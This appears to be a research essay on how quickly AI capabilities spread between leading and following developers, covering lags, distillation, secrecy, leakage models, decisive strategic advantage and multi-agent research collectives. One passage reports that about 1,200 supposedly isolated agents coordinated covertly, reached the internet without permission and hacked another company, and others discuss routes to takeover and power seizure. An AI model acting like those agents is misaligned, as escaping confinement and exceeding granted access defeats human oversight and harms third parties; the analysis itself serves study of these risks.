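A model can also lag much further in one skill than it does on average. Raschka estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

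### Models that nobody outside can test

All these figures are based on released models, and developers often have better unreleased ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equal one in August and releases it at once. The measured lag is four months, but the follower reached the capability seven months after the leader.

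This makes the measured lag too short only if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. That seems likely when the follower is an open-weight developer, since these developers gain attention by releasing a strong model quickly, while the leaders have safety and commercial reasons to wait. Between two leading companies, the measured lag could be too short or too long.

### Four months from o1 to R1

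OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said the model got better with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked but had few details.

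DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released the weights of the full version, R1, in January 2025. Raschka counts 130 days between o1's preview and R1's release. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than five months after OpenAI previewed o1. But Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, had heard that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This account is hearsay, and the two weeks exclude the time between OpenAI finishing o1 and announcing it, which was probably long. If the account is true, though, a follower's release date can greatly overstate how long it took to learn a method.

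Academics did something similar in biology. Within seven months of seeing AlphaFold 2's results, a small team had built RoseTTAFold from a rough outline of the design. It scored about 80% on a measure of prediction accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. In both cases, outsiders who knew that something was possible reproduced most of the result within months. However, both are famous successes, and people rarely write about failed attempts to reproduce a secret method.

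### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model on a larger one's probabilities for every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the finished answers, but a model can still learn a lot from them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

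Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. It alleges that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could have supplied 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It admits that the evidence is thin. Distilled models often do better on well-known tests than on other work, and they still need their own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task. A leader can also prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private.

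### Cheaper for everyone, better for the leader

A follower can keep matching the leader's earlier capabilities without ever catching up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so whoever spends most still gets the best model and usually discovers new capabilities first.

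Suppose the leader always has ten times as much computing power as a follower, both use equally good algorithms, and effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. The follower will reach the leader's present level after log 10 / log *g* years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Follower's lag | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (cheaper chips and better algorithms, with constant spending) | 18 months | 10 times |
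| 10-fold (Genewein and colleagues' estimate, which includes rising spending) | 12 months | 10 times |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 10 times |

Faster progress shortens the lag in time without bringing the follower any closer in effective compute. So the shorter lag that UK AISI found in cyber might partly reflect faster progress at the frontier, rather than followers getting better at catching up.

The calculation also gives a rough estimate of how much followers gain from other developers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute should be at least a year behind. Lags of four to eight months correspond to only a two- to fivefold gap in effective compute. Followers therefore seem to get two to five times as much from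 their chips as this simple model predicts, which fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation. But part of the difference may arise because public benchmarks overstate followers' abilities, because leaders have better models they haven't released, or because leaders spend much of their computing on something other than their best model.

Pilz and colleagues also consider cases where their assumptions fail. If a task has a performance ceiling, followers catch up, as they did with reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. If the leader keeps its better algorithms private or increases its spending faster than the others, the gap widens. Releasing a model's weights lets followers skip the cost of training.

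### Do developers publish less?

Leading companies publish less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics use to grade developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria also changed. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are a recent example.

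Many Chinese developers still publish detailed reports with their weights, but company policies change. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, released open weights after R1's success. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta has retreated from its 2024 commitment to openness. As long as the followers publish more than the leaders, the leaders can read about the followers' discoveries more easily than the followers can read about theirs.

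Developers have become more secretive, but the lags between them have not yet grown much longer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on average from 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. Either papers were never the main way knowledge spread, or distillation and staff moves have largely replaced them.

### Do results leak faster than ideas?

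An experimental result can leak just as easily as an idea. OpenAI more or less announced with o1 that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works at large scale, a result that fits in one sentence. A result is also more useful to a rival than the idea alone, because it shows which of many plausible ideas to use chips on. Suppose a leading developer tests 50 ideas and one works. A rival that learns which one needs a single test to confirm it, plus some more to get the details right, whereas a rival that learns only that one of the 50 works needs about 25 tests on average to find it.

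The rest of what the leader learned is much harder to obtain. Its logs also contain the 49 failures, how close each came to working, and the settings that made the difference. Published papers rarely include these details. DeepSeek's paper on R1 was an exception, since it described two failed approaches. One graded each step of the model's reasoning, and the other searched through possible answers as game-playing programs do. Readers could avoid spending months on the same attempts, or try to find out what DeepSeek had done wrong.

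Spending estimates suggest that followers avoid some experiments but far from all of them. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took a larger share of research computing at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI, but still less than a quarter. Copying some results would produce this pattern, and a modest saving also fits Mansfield's finding that imitation cost about two-thirds as much as the original. But three companies are a tiny sample, and a company with fewer chips might run fewer experiments even if it could not copy anyone.

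A follower also has to wait for its own training run, even if it learns everything on the day of a rival's release. Epoch AI gives the example of a three-month wait, during which the leader moves further ahead. In AI software, this delay may now be longer than the time the central idea takes to leak.

As AI systems do more of the research, departing staff may spread less knowledge and theft may spread more. An AI agent can record every experiment it runs and its reason for running it, so less of a company's knowledge would exist only in researchers' heads, and those who left would take less with them. A thief who copied the logs could get the results of years of failed experiments in one night, which no spy could have got from the bomb designers at Los Alamos.

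### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar formulas for turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants are easy to compute even for large tables, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

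Neither company needed an experiment. Both had strong models, the same published mathematics and a famous problem to try, which are the conditions under which Merton expected several people to make the same discovery independently. So when several developers advance together, the need for experiments isn't necessarily the reason. Developers with similar abilities can also reach the same result at about the same time because reasoning is fast for all of them.

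The release dates are weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than they seem. They show only that both companies had a proof by that day. One may have had its proof for weeks, and OpenAI may have published when it did because Anthropic had just done so. Information may also have leaked from one company to the other.

Such coincidences may be less common in AI training research than in mathematics. Everyone who worked on VP ≠ VNP could read the same papers, whereas each AI company starts from experimental results that its rivals have never seen. Rivals quickly followed o1 with similar models, which suggests that this is not always much of an obstacle, but they knew where to look from OpenAI's announcement.

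## Does slower progress keep rivals close to the leader?

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", which he defined as a "fast, local increase in capability" that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate). Hanson doubted the speed but decided that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He could imagine the whole AI industry growing very quickly, but found it much harder to imagine one project getting far ahead of its competitors.

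Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, which is close to a human version of recursive self-improvement. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

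He expected the same of AI. Projects would stay close together if most progress came from accumulated knowledge, if developers followed common standards, if information leaked, and if each project needed things that others made. They would spread apart if quality depended on a few crucial design choices, or if each success made the next one easier.

Yudkowsky thought the crucial design choices mattered most. He also thought that AI systems with different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned, so each system's improvements would stay at home and compound. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change separates a chain reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing. He described three kinds of technology:

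- Nobody pulls far ahead, even if the competitors share nothing.
- One competitor pulls ahead if they share nothing, but sharing prevents it.
- One more discovery lets its owner take over, even if everyone has shared everything until then.

Yudkowsky put AI in the last group, where leaks make little difference. Hanson asked what evidence there was for such a run of powerful discoveries. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and Hanson thought even that fell far short of what Yudkowsky's scenario required.

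Later AI development has undermined views held by both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but developers built today's language models in roughly that way. He was more accurate in adding that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, since most of the data is human writing. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would arrive as many narrow, specialized systems, and the success of general-purpose models supports that view.

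But Yudkowsky underestimated sharing. In 2008 a new AI program rarely used what another had learned. Developers now build on downloaded weights, and they can use distillation to train one model on text produced by another, even if the two have different designs. Most developers also use the transformer, the kind of common standard Hanson had in mind. The leading companies are only months apart.

Yudkowsky had written that smooth progress up to average human ability, driven by researchers rather than by the AI itself, would count against him "to some degree". Progress has roughly followed that course. But his main claim was about what happens once AI can improve itself with little human help. METR estimates that one company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that developers are only now approaching that point. Hanson's view fits the history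 better so far, but nobody has yet observed a race in which AI does most of the research.

### What a six-month lag is worth

At today's pace, a company six months behind the leader is missing six months of progress. If both companies progressed ten times as fast and the follower stayed six months behind, it would be missing progress that takes five years at today's pace.

Whether it would stay six months behind depends partly on how quickly knowledge leaks. A simple model shows the effect:

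dG/dt = D − kG

G is the gap between the leader and a rival, measured in years of progress at today's pace. D is the difference in how fast they advance by their own efforts, and k is the rate at which leakage closes the gap. The numbers below illustrate the model and are not estimates.

Suppose the leader makes one year of progress per year by its own efforts and the follower makes 0.2, so the difference, D, is 0.8. Suppose also that the leakage rate, k, is 1 per year. The gap widens until leakage offsets the leader's faster progress, which happens when the gap reaches D/k, or 0.8 years of progress. From then on the follower advances as fast as the leader, but four fifths of its progress is copied.

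| Speed of each actor's own research | Speed of copying | Gap, in years of progress at today's pace | Follower's lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Today's | 0.8 | 10 months |
| 10 times | Today's | 8 | 10 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.7 | 3 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.8 | 1 month |
| Half | Today's | 0.4 | 10 months |
| Half | Half | 0.8 | 19 months |

If research speeds up tenfold and copying does not, rivals stay ten months behind the leader, but the gap in capability grows tenfold. Anyone who tracked only release dates would miss the wider gap.

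Slower research narrows the gap if copying continues at today's speed. But if experiments slow copying as much as they slow discovery, the gap stays at 0.8 and the lag doubles. The need for experiments therefore keeps rivals close only if it slows discovery more than copying. That is plausible when a result is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as one good idea among fifty. It is much less plausible in chipmaking, where a rival that knows the recipe still has to tune its own machines through months of trial runs.

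The gap would also take time to grow. If both actors sped up tenfold overnight but copying stayed at the same speed, the gap would grow from 0.8 to 3.6 in six months and to 5.4 in a year. A short acceleration would end before the gap reached 8, and leakage would then begin to narrow the gap.

AI could change k in either direction. It could help a follower reproduce a result from a hint, search through stolen files, or break into the leader's computers. But a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems had replaced the researchers, because no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the staff. The commenter also expects the leader's AI to be much better at keeping hackers out.

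Human employees leak secrets through gossip and job changes, but an AI workforce can leak them too. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into another company. A developer that cannot confine its agents to a test environment should not rely on them to protect its secrets.

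### When does a lead become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of this question in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for an actor "to achieve complete world domination". If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, he argued, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to overpower the rest. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way.

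Bostrom compared these durations with the lags in earlier technology races, including nuclear weapons and space flight. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, and sent its first astronaut into space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin's flight. With lags like these, the leader would finish a two-week takeoff before even a close rival began its own, but a close rival would have time to start during a takeoff of twenty years.

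The comparison is sensible, but we can learn little from it about how much a lead is worth. The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union did, and the delay caused no lasting harm. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was less overwhelming than it sounds, because the country had only about ten bombs in the middle of 1946. It also never used the monopoly to try to rule the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that hold human governments back.

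Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, challenged the comforting half of Bostrom's account. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took as his starting point a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He then argued as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910.
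2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much, because they still depend on people and institutions. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union was slow to copy the atomic bomb.
4. Investors or a government can support a project for several years while it keeps its discoveries to itself.
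5. So one project could build up a large enough lead and keep it.

Each project can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with. It can lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

His calculation contains an error. In his scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that era's pace, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years he requires.

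Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument because of a more serious error. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If developers together find 100 ideas a year, a leader with 100 ideas that nobody else knows is a year ahead. If they start finding 1,000 ideas a year and publish most of them, the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secrets to stay a year ahead.

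Keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would then be almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. In the gap model, D hardly rises in this case because most of the extra progress reaches everyone. The tenfold rows of the table instead assume that each actor's own research speeds up tenfold.

So whether rivals stay close depends heavily on how much of the world's progress the leader produces itself. Kokotajlo thinks a company that does 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. The figure is a guess, but the industry has moved in the direction that worries him, since a few companies do much of the frontier research and publish less of it than they used to.

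Christiano objected mainly to the idea that a company could do this. As quoted in the *Review*, he agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of its government without defeating it, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods, all of which AI would make more effective.

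### Could one country outgrow the others?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson considers a peaceful route to dominance. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones.

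In his simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so dY/dt = cY², where Y is output and c is a constant. For example, one economy might produce 60 units a year and another 40, with no trade or copying between them.

| Larger economy's output | Smaller economy's output | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

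The table omits the constant c because it affects only the timing. Halving c would double the time the economies take to reach each row but leave their shares unchanged. In this model, slower growth therefore doesn't keep the smaller economy close to the larger one. That would require a link between them, such as trade or copying.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for the leader to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull ahead without trading with the others. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This figure only makes sense if US output rises eightfold relative to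 the rest of the world's, since a 25% share cannot itself grow eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines all countries temporarily losing two thirds of their output. A leader with more than half of world output could accept this loss, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms, because the loss might be brief in a very fast-growing economy.

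Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. Besides the leaks that already occur between AI developers, foreigners could take apart any robot they bought. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, he expects American AI systems to teach German workers to build better machines in German factories. The resulting robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

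Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try, by extending export controls against authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might worry that some of them would later do the same to the rest. If 51 equal partners can outgrow 49 others, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

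A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so far more is available in space. A country that produced 90% of the world's output might claim most of the solar system's resources before its rivals caught up, though this would require technology far beyond today's. Catching up in technology would not by itself give the rivals those resources.

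Davidson finds the same outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible" for a single company. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and its factories and robots doubled every month, it would pass that total in nine months. Davidson estimated that they would at first double about once a year. At that rate it would take almost nine years, though he later came to expect somewhat faster growth. The company would have to keep its monopoly and keep the government from interfering throughout.

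### Factories and weapons

Economic output is only one form of power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, considers how AI could also affect deterrence, military force and a state's ability to adapt to a changing world. A lead can matter without being decisive. Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of economic power, much as its labour is now.

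The need to build factories can delay or weaken a technical lead. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky observed that nobody panics when a laboratory shows a 50% improvement in computer hardware, because somebody still has to build a new factory to use it. If people could rebuild everything instantly, he wrote, the same result might start an international military crisis.

Suppose a leader's AI designs a better drone six months before a rival's does, and each then needs a year to set up production. If the leader makes 10,000 drones a month, it will have 60,000 when the rival starts production. A rival with three times the factory capacity would match its total in another three months. The leader's head start is still six months, because both need the year of setup, but that year gives the rival more time to steal the design or work out a defence.

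New weapons also need trials. The F-35 fighter first flew in December 2006, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. Faulty software and poor management caused much of the delay, so AI could probably shorten it a lot.

Some military questions are much harder to answer by experiment. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker might have to destroy ten missile submarines at sea before any of them could fire. If it has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To be 99% sure of success, it would need a 99.9% chance against each submarine. Showing with 95% confidence that a method is that reliable takes about 3,000 consecutive successful trials. The attacker could practise on its own submarines, but not on the rival's forces under wartime conditions. A very capable AI might give the attacker strong reasons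 to expect success, but the full attack would still be untested, and any submarine that survived could fire on the attacker's cities.

Computer attacks are different because attackers can test them on copies of the target's software in minutes. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a modest lead could become decisive, but they add that cyber defences can also improve at the speed of AI. Organisations may still be slow to install those defences.

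Chan and colleagues also worry about power within a country. Laws, courts and rival institutions can restrain a powerful group only as long as it cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. People with secret access to a frontier system could use it to persuade key officials. Later, if AI performed the main functions of the state, anyone trying to seize power would need far fewer people to cooperate. Neither route requires a new factory or a long laboratory trial, so the need for physical experiments would do little to slow them.

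### How rivals might react

Rivals could stop a leader without catching up. Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unprecedented. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets, but its enemies never stopped it. Today's largest data centres are also too big to hide.

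Hanson worried that talk of a race with one winner could make the race more dangerous. If enough people believe that whoever develops a technology first will dominate everyone else, they will refuse to share it and may attack others to stop them from getting it, even if the belief is false. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the technology itself.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this belief is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a country that is losing the race has a strong reason to go to war before its rival builds superintelligence. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. It would be a prisoner's dilemma if each side did better by racing whatever the other did. This makes cooperation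 look more achievable, but only if both sides think the risks of a race outweigh the prize for winning it.

Slower progress would help governments most with decisions of this kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast while people think at their normal speed. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

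Slower progress would give governments more time to set up inspections and negotiate limits on AI research, but it would also give a worried rival longer to plan an attack on the leader's data centres. Which happens depends on whether rivals can see what the leader is doing and believe its promises, and slower research does not ensure either.

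## Would self-improvement be collective, and would that spread power?

A community of AI systems doing research might improve AI much faster than one excellent system could, whether the systems belonged to one company or to many.

Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms of recursive self-improvement, by analogy with the ways in which humans became more capable:

- Design, the counterpart of genetic evolution. AI systems write better code, training methods and chip designs for their successors.
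- Cultural products. AI systems produce proofs, software tools, notes and training data that save later systems from repeating the work. AlphaZero's self-play worked in this way, with its basic design unchanged.
- Division of labour. Agents specialise, which saves resources, and the savings pay for more agents and further specialisation.

Einstein needed the writings of earlier physicists. Genewein and colleagues point out that he also could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

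Culture and cooperation account for most of humanity's recent gains because our genes change slowly. AI systems can rewrite their own code quickly, so changes to their design could matter far more for them. Division of labour is the only one of the three mechanisms that requires a group, and Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether it will play a large part. Today's groups of agents benefit mostly from working in parallel, and their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions.

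### The case for many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the picture of one mind improving itself until it far surpasses everyone. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is already collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway.
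2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation, such as language, writing and law, rather than from better individual brains.
3. Reasoning models also improve by becoming more social. When developers reward them only for correct answers, they start to write out debates between different points of view, and encouraging these debates makes them more accurate.
4. So the next explosion will come from billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents working together, and intelligence will grow "like a city".

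The history is broadly right, but AI need not repeat it, because developers can redesign a model in months. The internal debates are good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but they do little to show that AI will consist of many separate systems, since each debate takes place inside one model. The Sumerian example also gives little reason to expect shared power, because temples and palaces employed many of the scribes, and writing helped a few people govern many.

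In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) rely on research about scientific communities. Their main premise is that hard problems have many promising approaches that lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably identify these in advance. Researchers with different methods get stuck in different places, so a varied group explores more hypotheses and pursues unpopular ones for longer. It can also include both cautious and daring members, whereas one researcher would struggle to be both.

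Their example of an unpopular hypothesis is that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule this out, and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters carried on and turned out to be right. This is a good argument for dissent, but it also shows that having many owners does not guarantee dissent. The hospitals and universities that dropped the idea were largely independent of one another and still followed the same study.

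Singer and Garzino Demo also cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It shows when a varied group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to think alike. The theorem assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution when they see one. In AI research, recognising one often takes an experiment, so a group with more varied ideas would also need more computing power to test them.

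One company could, on its own, supply all the variety that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. They suggest making agents' answers more random and using instructions to give agents different perspectives. For the deepest differences, they suggest training agents on different data or building them with different architectures.

### Why experiments suit groups

Groups can run experiments side by side, try different things, and check each other's results. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, ten of which work. Its test detects every good idea but passes 5% of the bad ones, so the laboratory gets ten real discoveries and about 50 false ones. If another group independently retests those 60 or so ideas, only two or three of the false discoveries should pass again.

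The benefit depends on the second group making different mistakes. If half the false results came from a flaw in a test both groups use, those results would pass again, and about 26 false discoveries would remain. Singer and Garzino Demo propose that groups of AI agents try to replicate one another's findings without seeing how the first group worked. This would stop the second group from copying errors, but groups running the same model might still make the same ones.

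*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of running AI experiments in parallel. Its agents entered 30 past machine learning competitions. Each worker had its own chip, and all of them put their programs and scores into a shared database, from which the system picked good programs to improve or combine. The table gives the average percentage of competition entries that the agents beat.

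| Workers | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57 | 64 |
| Four, sharing results | 71 | 77 |
| Eight, sharing results | 72 | 76 |
| Eight, sharing nothing | 64 | 65 |

Eight workers running in parallel for three hours scored slightly higher than one worker running for 24, using the same total chip time. Their lead grew to 7.5 points once each side had used 144 chip-hours. But going from four workers to eight made no clear difference after a day. A formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results gives scores after a day of about 74 for eight workers, 83 for 100 and 89 for 10,000. Nobody tested more than eight workers, and the researchers chose a formula that assumes diminishing returns, so the larger figures are only illustrations.

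After three days, eight workers that shared nothing were barely ahead of a single worker. Eight companies that kept all their results secret would be in a similar position, while one company that owned all eight groups could pool their results. The advantage of sharing results is therefore a reason for research to be collective, but also for one owner to bring it together.

### When extra agents add little

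Trammell's concern that copies of one model make the same mistakes now has some measurements behind it. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent agents a team is really worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ stays at 0.1 as the team grows, 30 agents are worth about eight independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about ten.

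The experiments used teams of up to 30 copies of small open-weight models. On arithmetic word problems, 30 copies that could revise their own answers but not see one another's gave about as much variety as six independent agents. When the copies debated, this fell to the equivalent of about 1.8 agents. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies gave hardly more variety than one. Changing how the copies communicated did not remove this limit on variety, but mixing models from three developers did.

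Bertalanič and Fortuna used exam questions in their tests, where a varied set of wrong answers has little value. Agents that spend days on research might differ more, because each sees different experimental results. But if mixed teams keep their advantage, a leading developer has a reason to use its rivals' models as well as its own.

Coordination can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team given the same amount of computing. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones. Adding agents usually lowered performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose agents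 worked independently, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work.

If every agent talks to every other, communication grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text grew with the square of the number of agents, and that performance rose at first and then fell. For one model, accuracy on logic problems dropped by about 27% as the team grew from one copy to eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds diminishing returns, but reports that teams scale better when their structure limits who talks to whom.

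Singer and Garzino Demo expect coordination overhead to be "often negligible" for AI, since models have no personal quarrels. These measurements suggest that they are too optimistic. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that a collective can outperform every member and still need more total work than one system with the same combined resources, because organising takes work too. Having a single agent keep the records and direct the others can avoid some of this work. If central direction usually takes less work, large collectives may work best under one manager, which would make a single owner more likely.

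### Ten thousand agents, one owner

OpenAI's proof about fluid flow is the most impressive example so far of a large AI collective. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

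Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The company encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours into the project, and checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

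The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or about 48,000 tokens per message. They seem to have worked a lot between messages, unlike the debating copies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, which read every other copy's answer in each round. This may have helped keep the agents' approaches different.

We can't tell how much the size of the group mattered, because OpenAI did not report what 1,000 agents would have achieved, and it switched the agents to a better version of the model during the work. The earlier success with 100 agents suggests that much of the result was due to the model.

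The work had thousands of contributors, but OpenAI made every important decision about it. The company chose the problems, moved the agents, decided which ideas each group received and announced the result. It also used a model that nobody outside the company could use.

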